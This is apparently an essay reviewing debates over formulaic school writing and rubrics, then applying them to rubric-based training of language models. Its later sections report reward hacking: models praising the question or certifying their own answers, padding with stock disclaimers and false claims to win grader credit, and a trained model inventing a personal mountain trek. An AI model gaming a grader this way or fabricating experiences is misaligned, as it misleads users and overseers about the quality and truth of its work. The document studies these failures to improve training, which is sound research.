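Mark Wiley, who coordinated composition teaching at a large American university, accepted that overworked teachers had good reasons to want a formula. His paper *The Popularity of Formulaic Writing (and Why We Need to Resist)* (2000) examines a strict formula similar to the five-paragraph essay, created by Jane Schaffer, a teacher in San Diego. A Schaffer essay has four paragraphs, and each body paragraph has at least eight sentences: a topic sentence, a concrete detail such as a fact or quotation, two sentences of commentary, a second detail, two more sentences of commentary and a concluding sentence. Pupils use a rubric to count their words, sentences and paragraphs, and to check the ratio of detail to commentary.

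Schaffer had some evidence for the ratio. Over a decade she counted words in hundreds of essays and concluded that high-graded essays had at least twice as much commentary as detail. But those writers presumably weren't counting, and wrote so much commentary because they had a lot to say. A pupil told to write two sentences about every quotation can reach the same ratio without having any ideas to express. Labaree's *The Five-Paragraph Fetish* connects school formulas with Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

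Commentary was also the hardest part for Schaffer's pupils, because it meant saying what they thought. Wiley points out that the method's planning exercises mostly help pupils find topic sentences and details, so pupils get the least help with commentary, which takes the most thinking.

Wiley mainly objects that a formula "forces premature closure on complicated interpretive issues". Campbell, a former high-school teacher, gives two examples in ASCD's *Beyond the Five-Paragraph Essay* (2014), both from students writing about Zora Neale Hurston's *Their Eyes Were Watching God*. Brandon thought he might have to change his thesis because he had five or six examples and needed only three. Susan couldn't find enough examples for her thesis, but she didn't want to change it because she had already written the introduction.

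Pupils can do this in good faith. Tremmel quotes Mike Rose's 1980 study of students with writer's block. One of them, Laurel, had included a passage that she knew didn't fit her paper. Two teachers had taught her that an essay needs at least three points, and she believed that with fewer "it's not strong".

Edward White, an English professor, was more cynical. After grading hundreds of exam essays in the summer of 2007, he wrote a five-paragraph essay in praise of five-paragraph essays, which Labaree quotes. White explained that one advantage of the form is that it works for any question: "Does God exist? Well you can say yes and give three reasons", or say no and give three others, and get a good grade either way. A good philosophy grader would also give top marks to either answer if it were well argued, but White is mocking graders who don't check whether the reasons are good.

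Labaree calls this formalism, meaning valuing a form for itself rather than for what it helps the writer achieve. He compares it to teaching children to invert and multiply when they divide by a fraction, which they can do without knowing why it works or when they would need it. But a child who follows the rule for fractions gets the right answer, while a pupil can follow the rule for essays perfectly and still argue badly.

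### A structure for beginners

Defenders of the form mostly recommend it as a place to start. In the well-known *In Defense of the Five-Paragraph Essay* (2006), Kerri Smith argues that it gives novices a structure they can use. Quentin Vieregge, in LibreTexts' *The Five-Paragraph Essay is Rhetorically Sound*, collects the metaphors that teachers use to make this case. David Gugin, who writes about students learning English as a second language, compares the form to a vessel and thinks that once students have it, they can concentrate on what to put in it. Susanna Benko compares it to scaffolding, which helps builders until the building can stand by itself and should then come down.

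Teachers have seen essay formulas help struggling students. Mark Anderson, who taught in New York, told Sawchuk that a freer workshop approach at his previous school had not worked well for students with disabilities or with weak spelling and grammar. The five-paragraph structure helped them state their ideas clearly, even when the ideas were very literal. Several teachers who used Schaffer's method told Wiley that struggling students improved quickly. Wiley agrees that such students gain something, because many of them would otherwise just retell the plot or copy out passages.

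The disagreement is largely about what to teach after the five-paragraph essay. NCTE (2021), the American association of English teachers, published a post that accepts the form as a good beginning but objects to teaching it as the only way to write. The teachers in Wiley's article thought students should stop using Schaffer's method by about age sixteen, but didn't know what to teach next. One student was so pleased with his results that he asked whether he could use the formula for everything he wrote.

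*The Five-Paragraph Essay and the Deficit Model of Education* (Brannon, Courtney and colleagues, 2008) is a reply to Smith and another defender, Byung-In Seo. They argue that teachers give the formula to weaker writers because they assume these pupils can't do anything harder. If so, the pupils who most need practice in deciding what to say get the least of it.

Too few good studies compare the five-paragraph essay with other ways of teaching writing to settle whether it serves students well. Steve Graham, who had then studied writing instruction for more than thirty years, told Sawchuk that there was not much research of this kind. Campbell writes that thirty years of research show that the formula serves students badly, but much of the evidence cited is indirect. For example, some studies found that students who rely on the formula pass standardised writing tests without earning the highest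 scores. The formula may hold them back, or weaker writers may be more likely to depend on it.

International comparisons have the same weakness. Connor and Ene, in *The five-paragraph essay is not globally recognized as good writing*, cite a 1988 study in which American students scored lower than students in Britain and New Zealand on several features of argumentative writing. They connect the result with how each country teaches writing, but the countries' schools differ in many other ways. They also say they know of no large-scale research focused on how teachers of English as a foreign language use the form. A fair test would randomly assign classes to the formula or an alternative, then compare what the pupils write a year later when nobody specifies a structure.

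### A teacher under a state test

Researchers know more about why teachers adopt the form. In *Learning to teach the five-paragraph theme*, Johnson, Thompson and colleagues (2003) followed one teacher, Leigh, for more than a year through observations, interviews and classroom documents. Leigh taught eighth graders, who are about thirteen, in a state whose compulsory writing test rewarded five-paragraph essays. Administrators played down the need to teach to the test. But her colleagues urged her to do it, and the community expected passing scores, so Leigh made the form her main tool for teaching writing. In a passage that Tremmel quotes, the researchers add that the form had helped Leigh stay organised when she was at school herself.

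A study of one teacher can't show how common this is, and the researchers did not set out to measure whether Leigh's pupils learned to write better. It does show that a scoring system can change what a teacher does, even against the advice of the teacher's managers. The test's designers also had a practical reason to like the form. Catherine Snow, an education professor at Harvard, told Sawchuk that a fixed structure makes it possible to compare and grade different students' answers. Connor and Ene describe teachers in Iran who have gone much further than Leigh, and whose pupils memorise ready-made essays to do well in English tests.

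### Frames for other people's views

Gerald Graff and Cathy Birkenstein dislike the five-paragraph essay but defend formulas. Their textbook *They Say / I Say*, first published in 2006, teaches academic writing through fill-in-the-blank sentences and is the closest precedent in education for virtue templates. Their paper *In Teaching Composition, 'Formulaic' Is Not a Four-Letter Word* explains that the usual school formula has pupils argue in "an isolation booth". Graff and Birkenstein want students to begin with what someone else has said and present their own argument as a response.

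Their frames come close to all four virtues, but each of them leaves the difficult part blank:

| Virtue | Wording that the frame supplies | What the writer still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | "Group X argues" | A restatement that the group would accept |
| Anticipating objections | "At this point you will probably object that" | An objection that threatens the thesis |
| Clear thesis | "Although it is often said that", followed by "I claim" | A claim that the argument supports |
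| Precise distinctions | "these debates obscure the far more important issue of" | A reason why separating the two issues matters |

Graff and Birkenstein think experienced writers absorb such moves from reading. Students who read less, or who don't read to imitate, may never notice them, so a teacher who refuses to spell them out leaves these students guessing. Even professional scientists get this sort of help. *Nature* asks contributors for two or three sentences comparing their main result with what people previously thought. This request has an advantage over a sentence frame because it specifies what the sentences have to do but leaves the wording to the author.

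Amy Lynch-Biniek's *Filling in the Blanks* (2009) accuses Graff and Birkenstein's book of formalism, of having students practise the form of academic argument separately from the ideas and disagreements that give it a point. Graff and Birkenstein reply that a frame can prompt students to have thoughts "that might not otherwise occur to them". They give a similar answer to Wiley, who wanted students to explore complications. Students often have no idea what to do when a teacher tells them to complicate an argument, and a sentence with a blank for the complication at least gets them started.

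This defence is persuasive for people like those in Kuhn's interviews who couldn't state an objection to their own view, since they might never consider one unless a worksheet had a space for it. But students can fill that space with any objection. A student defending compulsory voting could write, "At this point you will probably object that people should be free to stay at home. While it's true that freedom matters, I still maintain that voting should be compulsory." That is almost exactly how Reply A treats freedom. Another student could use the same frame to raise the problem of random ballots, the objection that makes Reply B worth reading.

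The second student would then reach the words "I still maintain", which imply that the objection leaves the thesis unchanged, but Reply B's objection calls for a narrower thesis. Graff and Birkenstein also have a frame for changing one's mind, which begins "I used to think", and they encourage students to adapt all of the frames. A language model can fill in the "I used to think" frame too, whether or not it ever favoured the earlier view.

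The book's templates are also less typical of academic writing than their inventors supposed. Kraemer (2017), in *Fact and Theory and Value Judgment*, describes a study by Zak Lancaster, who searched well over 100 million words by new undergraduates, more advanced students and scholars. Lancaster focused on how these writers raise objections and make concessions, and found that they generally don't use the templates. Their wording is less direct and seems more tactful than forceful.

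Kraemer doesn't think this settles whether to teach the frames, because a direct objection may be better practice for a beginner even if experts phrase theirs more gently. The finding is more of a problem for graders, because if good academic writers seldom announce an objection in the textbook's words, a grader who looks for those words will miss many of the best objections.

After more than thirty weeks of teaching, students on the longest course in Kraemer's own writing programme could explain what an author said, but most did little to examine how the author's claims, reasons and evidence fitted together. Kraemer describes this as all "They Say" and no "I Say".

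### Writing to the rubric

Rubrics raise many of the same questions. Schaffer's is close to a formula because it mostly measures whether the pupil has followed the instructions. Other rubrics, such as Harrell's for philosophy papers, describe qualities and let the pupil decide how to achieve them, but critics have objected to those as well.

Linda Mabry's *Writing to the Rubric* (1999) argued that when states standardise how they score writing, schools standardise how they teach it. Mabry wrote that pupils who complied with the rubric tended to get higher scores, but their writing was empty. Alfie Kohn's *The Trouble with Rubrics* (2006) used this to attack the main argument for rubrics, that different graders give the same essay similar marks. Kohn wrote that you can get people to agree about almost anything if you persuade them all to apply the same narrow criteria. He also thought that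 pupils who keep checking how well they are doing lose interest in the work.

In *Assessment as learning?* (2007), Harry Torrance describes a related pattern in colleges and workplace training in England. Tutors made the criteria very clear and then coached learners to meet them, often with repeated drafts and detailed feedback. More learners succeeded, but at less challenging work. Torrance calls the result "criteria compliance" and argues that it can take the place of learning. A conscientious tutor might take each of these steps, so this is a harder problem than laziness or cheating.

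D. Royce Sadler's objection applies even if nobody tries to exploit the rubric. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), Sadler points out that teachers sometimes judge work brilliant as a whole although it isn't outstanding on each criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them. Sometimes the quality that matters most is one that nobody thought to list. For example, Reply B's best feature is that it identifies an unstated premise that the argument needs. A grader with four boxes for the four virtues has no obvious place to record that, and might give it no credit.

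Ernesto Panadero and Anders Jonsson examined objections like these in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (2020). They found that much of the criticism rests on anecdotes or personal experience rather than studies, and that critics often have a narrow idea of what a rubric is. A complaint about how state tests are scored, for instance, may not apply to a teacher who discusses a rubric with a class and uses it to give feedback on drafts. They also point to growing evidence that rubrics can improve students' work.

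This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to abolish rubrics in classrooms. It helps a model developer less, because training turns a rubric into a score many thousands of times, which is much closer to the state test than to the discussion. Sadler's argument also doesn't depend on surveys of what happens in schools, because it is about whether any list drawn up in advance can capture quality. One good essay that scores badly is enough to illustrate it.

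The evidence about explicit teaching in general is better. Steve Graham and Dolores Perin's *A Meta-Analysis of Writing Instruction for Adolescent Students* (2007) combined results from experiments with pupils aged roughly nine to eighteen. The effects below are in standard deviations of writing quality.

| What teachers did | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Taught strategies for planning, revising or editing | 0.82 |
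| Set specific goals for the finished text | 0.70 |
| Used a "process" approach, with extended writing and several drafts | 0.32 |
| Had pupils study and imitate model texts | 0.25 |
| Taught grammar separately | −0.32 |

An effect of 0.82 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil who learned strategies would write better than about 79% of the comparison group. So critics of formulas can't reasonably claim that telling pupils what to do stops them from writing well. The average effect was even larger, at 1.14, for strategies taught through a programme called self-regulated strategy development, where the teacher demonstrates a strategy, helps pupils use it and gradually withdraws the help.

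The comparison didn't include the five-paragraph essay, so these results don't show that it works. Pupils using a planning strategy work out what to say before they write, for example by listing reasons on both sides and choosing among them, whereas the five-paragraph form only settles where their points go. Setting specific goals is closer to using a rubric, since some of the experiments asked pupils to include particular elements. But in those experiments, as in the ones on counterarguments, the higher ratings could partly reflect raters' liking for essays that contain the elements.

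### Nonsense with a perfect score

Some essay-scoring software gave high scores to meaningless essays, which human graders usually catch. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) and other companies developed such software because expert graders are slow and expensive. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, built a program called BABEL with Louis Sobel, Milo Beckman and Damien Jiang to show what the software was measuring. According to Labaree, BABEL takes any three keywords and writes an essay around them, and its essays could get a perfect score on the ETS assessment.

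The generator turned the words "classroom", "pedagogy" and "inequality" into a paragraph that includes the sentence "Pedagogy is the most fundamental trope of mankind" and the phrase "a howling classroom". Labaree concludes that the software rewarded big words and long sentences. Measuring these makes some sense in ordinary schoolwork, because pupils with large vocabularies often write well in other respects, but that connection disappears when a writer chooses words to raise the score.

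A modern language model would probably recognise the howling classroom in BABEL's essays as nonsense, but Reply A is harder to catch because each of its sentences makes sense and most are true.

### From pupils to models

A developer could easily repeat Schaffer's mistake. Admired philosophy papers probably contain more objections and distinctions than weak ones, and a developer who noticed this might reward models for including them. The models would then learn to include them, much as Schaffer's pupils learned to write two sentences of commentary. They could do this without being deceptive, just as Laurel wasn't being deceptive when she added an irrelevant passage to make up her three points. Developers, like test designers, also need marks that are cheap to produce and easy to compare, and checking whether a paper contains an objection takes much less work than deciding whether the objection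 is good.

The best argument for formulas in schools is that a frame helps beginners by reminding them of a move they would otherwise leave out. This argument is much weaker for current language models, which rarely need the reminder and instead need practice in the parts that the frames leave blank. Some of the critics' complaints also don't apply to models. Laurel's anxiety and the boredom that Schaffer's method caused have no clear equivalent in a model, and Brannon and colleagues were concerned with how schools treat weaker pupils.

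The biggest difference is that pupils can outgrow a scaffold. Melissa Mazzaferro, a teacher in Connecticut, told Sawchuk that when older students showed her college application essays in five paragraphs, she made them throw the essays out and start again. Some pupils also want to say things that don't fit the form. A model in training is guided only by its grader, and a rubric that gives points for a labelled distinction will keep giving them even after the model can reason well without the label.

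A developer can imitate the removal of scaffolding by dropping a criterion partway through training. But if the remaining criteria neither reward nor penalize a stock phrase that the dropped one rewarded, the model may keep using it. Schaffer said much the same about her pupils, some of whom never left the format because they liked knowing what to do with a blank page.

Training is also better than pupils at finding what a grader rewards. Perelman and his colleagues had to work out the weaknesses of the ETS software and then write a program to exploit them. Reinforcement learning can find and exploit such weaknesses without anyone planning it, so a model can end up regularly exploiting one that only one pupil in a thousand would stumble on.

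Campbell had heard her students debate the heroine's choices and the novel's ending in class. None of that appeared in their essays, so she realized the formula was hiding their thinking. Developers can make a similar comparison by testing a model on a task where the trained form can't be used, such as naming the premise that an argument most depends on. If the model's essay scores keep rising but its answers to that question don't improve, it has probably learned the form.

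## What happened when models were trained on criteria like these?

Developers have trained language models on criteria that resemble charity and clarity, mostly for political questions and everyday conversation. They describe what they rewarded in some detail but rarely measure how much the reward changed the model. The best controlled evidence comes from medicine and science.

### Rewarding Claude for even-handedness

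Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded its Claude models for something close to charity. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls the method character training. The company writes a list of traits in the first person, then uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that are closer to them. One trait is "I try to understand and explain different perspectives with nuance". Another is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal, and it includes the line "I want to come across as thoughtful and fair".

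A grader who sees only the response will find it easier to check whether the model comes across as fair than whether it understands a view. Some of the traits also discourage a clear thesis. A model with these traits is meant to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues and keep its opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control to itself. That is reasonable for a product that people of all political views use, but a philosophy essay has to defend a position.

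In November 2025 Anthropic published an evaluation of six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts about 150 political topics, most of them American. The prompts in a pair make the same request from opposite sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. It counted a pair as even-handed if the two answers were about equally helpful.

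| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers that acknowledge opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%. Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views almost as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did but was much less even-handed. So a model can regularly mention opposing views and still argue one side better than the other.

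The measure of opposing views is the closest thing in the evaluation to a criterion for anticipating objections, but it would make a bad one. The grader looks partly for statements with "however" and "although". In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the scale runs from 1, a clear and confident argument, to 5, an answer with so much hedging that its position is hard to make out. An answer counts only if the grader thinks it probably deserves a 4 or 5. An essay that states one strong objection fairly and then refutes it might score 2 and not count, while an essay with so many caveats that its thesis is unclear would count. A developer who used the measure as a reward would therefore be training the model to obscure its thesis. Anthropic used it to evaluate its models, not to train them, and treats even-handedness as the main result.

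Comparing answers in pairs is a better test of fairness because it catches a model that is polite to everyone but argues harder for one side. A model can still pass by arguing equally badly for both sides. With a few words changed, Reply A would make an equally empty case against compulsory voting, and the pair would be even-handed. Graders also differ in how much substance they require. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, when tried as the grader, sometimes passed pairs in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it, while Claude marked those pairs down.

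These disagreements were uncommon. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness in 92% of cases and with Opus 4.1 in 94%, while human graders in a similar comparison agreed only 85% of the time. But most pairs were even-handed, so graders would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.55 with GPT-5 and 0.76 with Opus 4.1.

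These results don't show what the character training did, because Anthropic did not test a version of Claude without it. Anthropic also ran the Claude models with their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The prompt included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic has found that such prompts can noticeably affect the results. Gemini scored slightly higher than Claude without a system prompt. Newer Claude models score about the same as the earlier ones. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), which traces the principle of even-handedness to Claude's constitution, reports scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 but gives no figure for opposing views.

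### Kimi K2 and the ban on hedging

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used criteria that push in nearly the opposite direction. *Kimi K2* (2025) explains that the company's K2 model learned tasks without checkable answers partly by judging its own work. The model wrote several answers to a prompt, then compared them two at a time against a set of rubrics. Under the core rubrics, an answer should be brief, address the user's actual question, sound natural and conversational, and keep a neutral tone without flattery. It should also make a choice if the user expects one.

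Two more rules are meant to prevent reward hacking. An answer must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good. These rules would catch some virtue templates, such as "What a thoughtful argument" or "This is a charitable reconstruction". They would probably miss Reply A's "their view deserves respect", because it compliments the people who disagree rather than the user, the question or the reply.

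K2's developers warn that, as a side effect, the rules may make K2 sound too certain about ambiguous or subjective questions. The rules discourage disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and favoring one decisive answer may make the model less likely to answer cautiously or present several perspectives. The developers don't measure how often this happens.

Anthropic's measure of opposing views rewards heavy hedging, while K2's rubrics penalize it. Neither rule depends on the evidence, but a good philosophical answer hedges as much as the evidence requires, which on some questions is hardly at all.

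During training, Moonshot also kept updating the critic on tasks with known answers, hoping that better judgment on those would carry over to subjective tasks. That would be very useful for philosophy if it worked. But Cooper and colleagues found that models with lengthy reasoning were hardly better at judging philosophical critiques, which is a reason for doubt, though they studied a different kind of training. People liked the resulting model, K2. In Moonshot's own tests on Chinese prompts, its answers beat those of a version of ChatGPT 65% of the time and lost 17% of the time. But Moonshot doesn't compare K2 with a version trained without the rubrics, so the rubrics may have had little to do with its success.

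### Rubicon and the tricks it had to block

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) describe Rubicon, a system they built for tasks in the humanities, creative writing and emotional support. They collected more than 10,000 rubrics, some written by people and some by language models, and trained a mid-sized open model on about 5,000 examples. The model's average score on seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and following instructions rose from 65.3 before training to 70.5 after.

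The gains came with trade-offs. A model trained only on creativity and empathy scored about 6 points lower on each of two tests of following strict instructions. A model trained only on instructions scored 2.2 points lower on a test of emotional intelligence. Huang and colleagues call this the seesaw effect, and they reduced it by training on instructions first and creative tasks later. A rubric for philosophy might cause the same problem, since the virtues it rewards can also conflict.

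In the early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria without getting better. The researchers looked through answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks into types, and wrote a new rubric to block them. An answer scores zero, whatever its other merits, if the model opens by praising the user's question or praises its own answer. Moonshot banned the same two habits. Huang and colleagues report that the new rubric prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed them to train for longer.

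Models evidently learn easily to claim that their own answers are good. *OPD Before RL* (2026) includes instructions for a grader that judges each criterion twice. The grader first decides whether an ordinary grader would mark the criterion as met, and then whether the answer really meets it, ignoring any text aimed at winning credit. One of the tricks listed in the instructions is "unsupported self-certification", in which an answer claims to be complete or correct instead of demonstrating it.

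Reply A would get past all these defences. It doesn't praise the question, mention a grader or describe itself as balanced. It raises a real objection but answers it poorly, and *OPD Before RL* specifically instructs the grader not to treat weak prose or ordinary mistakes as hacking. The defences work on comments that a model adds to its answer, but a virtue template is harder to filter out because it is part of the answer.

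*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes another defence, which is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that a simple template is less reliable. This might help against a template that covers only some of the criteria. But Reply A met all four criteria in the earlier worked example, so it would get full marks on any selection from them. Reply B would get the same score whenever the criterion about distinctions was left out, but would never score higher.

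Rubicon also gave diminishing rewards for improvement on any one criterion beyond a certain level. In a philosophy rubric, this could stop a fourth objection from earning as much as the first.

One of Rubicon's sample answers suggests a risk in using criteria for sincerity. The researchers wanted a plain, restrained style, and their rubric treats any hint of artificiality as a serious failure. They asked, "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The original model replied that it doesn't have personal moments as people do. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with numb fingers and a near fall. Huang and colleagues present this as an example of more human and expressive writing, but none of the criteria concerned whether the story was true. A user might have wanted fiction, and one sample proves little, but a model rewarded for sounding as if it had changed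 its mind could similarly invent the change.

### An experiment with a weak grader and a strong one

It is hard to tell from finished products how much of a higher score reflects real improvement. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model on about 12,500 medical prompts, and separately on about 19,800 scientific ones, with a different rubric for each prompt. They ran the training twice in each field, changing only the grader.

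The weak grader was GPT-4o mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the strong grader was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the graders' verdicts but did not influence the training. Before training began, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of verdicts in both fields. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and when it was wrong, it was usually too generous.

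Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the grader had just started to credit and calculated what they call the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a credit counts as deserved if even one panel member agrees with the grader.

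With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Late in the medical run, then, no panel member could see about two thirds of the apparent progress. The rate rose by a similar amount when the researchers repeated the medical run with models two and four times as large. With the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

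Scores on HealthBench followed a similar pattern. The original model scored 21.4%. With the weak grader, it reached 29.3% at step 200 and then fell to 27.7%, although its training reward was still rising. With the strong grader, it finished at 31.6%.

The panel can be wrong too. On a 100-point measure of agreement with medical and scientific experts, its members scored between 79 and 81, and GPT-4o mini scored about 75. This small gap could still lead to such different results. The experts had judged ordinary answers from older models, whereas training favours answers that the grader overrates, so even a fairly rare mistake can become common.

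Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. In the runs with a weak grader, this likelihood stopped rising at about the same time as the panel's scores, while the training reward showed no sign of a problem. The method depends on the model writing well when it has the rubric, so it could miss a model that was only learning a template.

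### Three ways to fool a grader

The four runs produced 53,447 undeserved credits, and the researchers used language models to sort them by cause. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the share due to each cause was almost the same for both graders and barely changed during training.

The experiments covered only medicine and science, so the claim that graders would make the same mistakes with philosophy is an inference. The examples in the table show how these mistakes might affect Reply A.

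| The grader's mistake | Share of errors | A criterion for philosophy | How Reply A could get undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | Raises an objection to the thesis and answers it adequately | It raises the objection about freedom, and the grader overlooks the weak answer |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Restates the reason given for compulsory voting | It never mentions the poor, but the grader knows the original argument and assumes that A has it in mind |
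| Checks the topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | Asks whether the new voters would punish a government that neglected the poor | It raises a different objection to compulsory voting, and the grader counts that one |

The third mistake could also affect charity, if a grader accepted respect for opponents in place of an accurate account of their reasons. The second is close to being too charitable to the model. Filling in what a writer left out is a good way to read an opponent, but a grader who does it may credit the model with reasoning it didn't supply.

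More specific criteria would not be enough to prevent these errors. The rubrics in this experiment were already specific to each prompt, and their most common type of criterion required a particular factual statement, but graders still gave credit for answers that were merely on the right subject.

### Higher scores and worse answers

A grader can also apply every criterion correctly and still reward the wrong thing. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong grader and had the three panel models compare its answers with those of the original. When the judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

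| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges without rubrics still had instructions to rate conciseness, count false claims, and prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. These instructions amounted to a short general rubric, so part of the 78.4% reflects what they favored. Someone who wanted thorough answers and didn't mind padding might have preferred the trained model more often, though few people would want an answer that is less relevant and contains more mistakes.

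The researchers suspect that the training rubrics focused too much on what an answer should contain. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) distinguishes presence-based criteria, which require a text to include something, from absence-based ones, which require it to avoid something, such as a contradiction or an invented fact. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that presence-based ones carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

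The model improved most on criteria it could meet with stock wording. Its success rate rose from 25.6% to 60.4% on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, but only from 21.1% to 33.7% on specific factual statements. Disclaimers have the same advantage as virtue templates because they suit almost any medical question, while a specific fact suits only a few. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that under a weighted sum, these easy gains can make up for a missed critical criterion.

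The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. When the model met more presence-based criteria on a given prompt, its answer tended to be longer and to include more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed, so the model seems to have made more false claims because it wrote more, not because it became more careless.

All of this evidence is correlational. The researchers did not run the obvious test, which would be to train a second model on rubrics with more absence-based criteria. They say the cause remains open, and the answers might have grown longer for some other reason. The effect was also smaller on HealthBench's prompts, where the judges without rubrics lowered the trained model's overall rating by only 0.24 points.

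If the explanation is right, a simple rubric of the four virtues would have a problem, because the four criteria in the earlier worked example all reward the presence of a feature and nothing would offset them. Training on them would probably produce longer essays with more objections and distinctions, which give the model more chances to misdescribe an opponent. These misdescriptions would be hard to notice, because readers can look up a false medical claim but may not recognise an unfair summary of a view they have never held.

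Rubric training can produce better results than this, at least by some measures. For *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) wrote a detailed rubric for each of 19,000 writing tasks and gave it to the model with the task. They point out that a criterion such as argument quality is too vague until it names what a grader should look for. Their descriptions of argument quality can cover whether the evidence is relevant, whether it supports the conclusion and whether the writer explains the connection. A small model trained this way improved from 0.681 to 0.863 on WritingBench, a test of practical and creative writing, and the researchers found that the gains held up with other evaluators.

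That score is slightly higher than the 0.859 of Kimi K2, a model roughly 250 times as large. Detailed guidance may make up for that difference in size, but WritingBench also grades each text against a list of criteria made for the task, so a model trained to write to such lists has an advantage on it that may not matter to a reader.

### How models write essays now

Models already write argumentative essays in a recognisable pattern, whether or not rubrics contributed to it. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23,381 essays by models from five developers with 1,487 essays that people had written for debates in the *New York Times* and *Boston Review*. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models made the same main argument, that people should keep the hygiene that prevents disease but stop pursuing total sterility. Only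 two of the nine human writers argued anything similar. Others wrote about religious purification, or about how definitions of hygiene differ between cultures.

Across the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Some of this difference is probably because editors invited the human contributors, presumably wanting them to disagree, while the models were given only the question. When the researchers asked for a varied set of essays, the models produced more variety, but a typical model still covered only about half of the main arguments people made.

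The models' essays also resembled one another in structure and tone. Models were more likely than people to open with the thesis, then support it and end with a proposal. They followed a paragraph of support directly with a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people, who more often added further support. On questions with two clear sides, 63.4% of the models' essays and 76.1% of the human essays took a strong stance.

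The supporting points differed too. A human writer arguing about flood protection cited Hurricane Sandy, while models tended to use abstract concepts, unnamed research and careful generalities that are hard to disprove. Reply A's remark that a healthy democracy needs everyone to take part is a similar generality.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that people who relied heavily on a model to write an essay used more statistics and expert opinion than people who wrote without one, and that model-written essays drew less on personal experience. *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) tested how several older models improved existing arguments. The strongest model mostly merged and reworded sentences. On student essays, it merged sentences about three to eight times per text but added a new sentence less than once per two texts. Other models rated the results as more persuasive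 and more coherent. An argument that ignores a serious objection usually needs at least one new sentence to address it, so this kind of editing would leave the objection unanswered.

These studies don't show where the habits come from. Kim and colleagues suggest that training may favour safe and widely acceptable answers, but they did not compare the same models before and after training. They also tested whether automatic evaluators would encourage the pattern. They showed six evaluators 550 pairs of essays in which a person and a model defended the same main argument. Five preferred the model's essay in at least 89% of the debates, including one that scored 15 aspects of argument quality and chose the model's essay in 96%. The sixth, which specialised in creative writing, had no clear preference.

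All six evaluators also tended to prefer essays with common arguments to those with unusual ones. A developer who used one of them as a grader would probably get more essays like those models already write. That would matter little if those essays are better argued, which they may be. Kim and colleagues measured variety, not quality, so we can't tell from their results whether the evaluators were responding to good arguments or to a familiar form.

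## Can a grader tell a good objection from one that only looks good?

Researchers can test what a grader responds to by giving it arguments that experts have already judged. Cooper and colleagues built a dataset of such arguments, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). Each entry contains a text defending a position, a critique of that text, and at least one expert's ratings of the critique. By August 2026, LMCA had 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, on subjects including ethics, decision theory, politics and the risks of AI.

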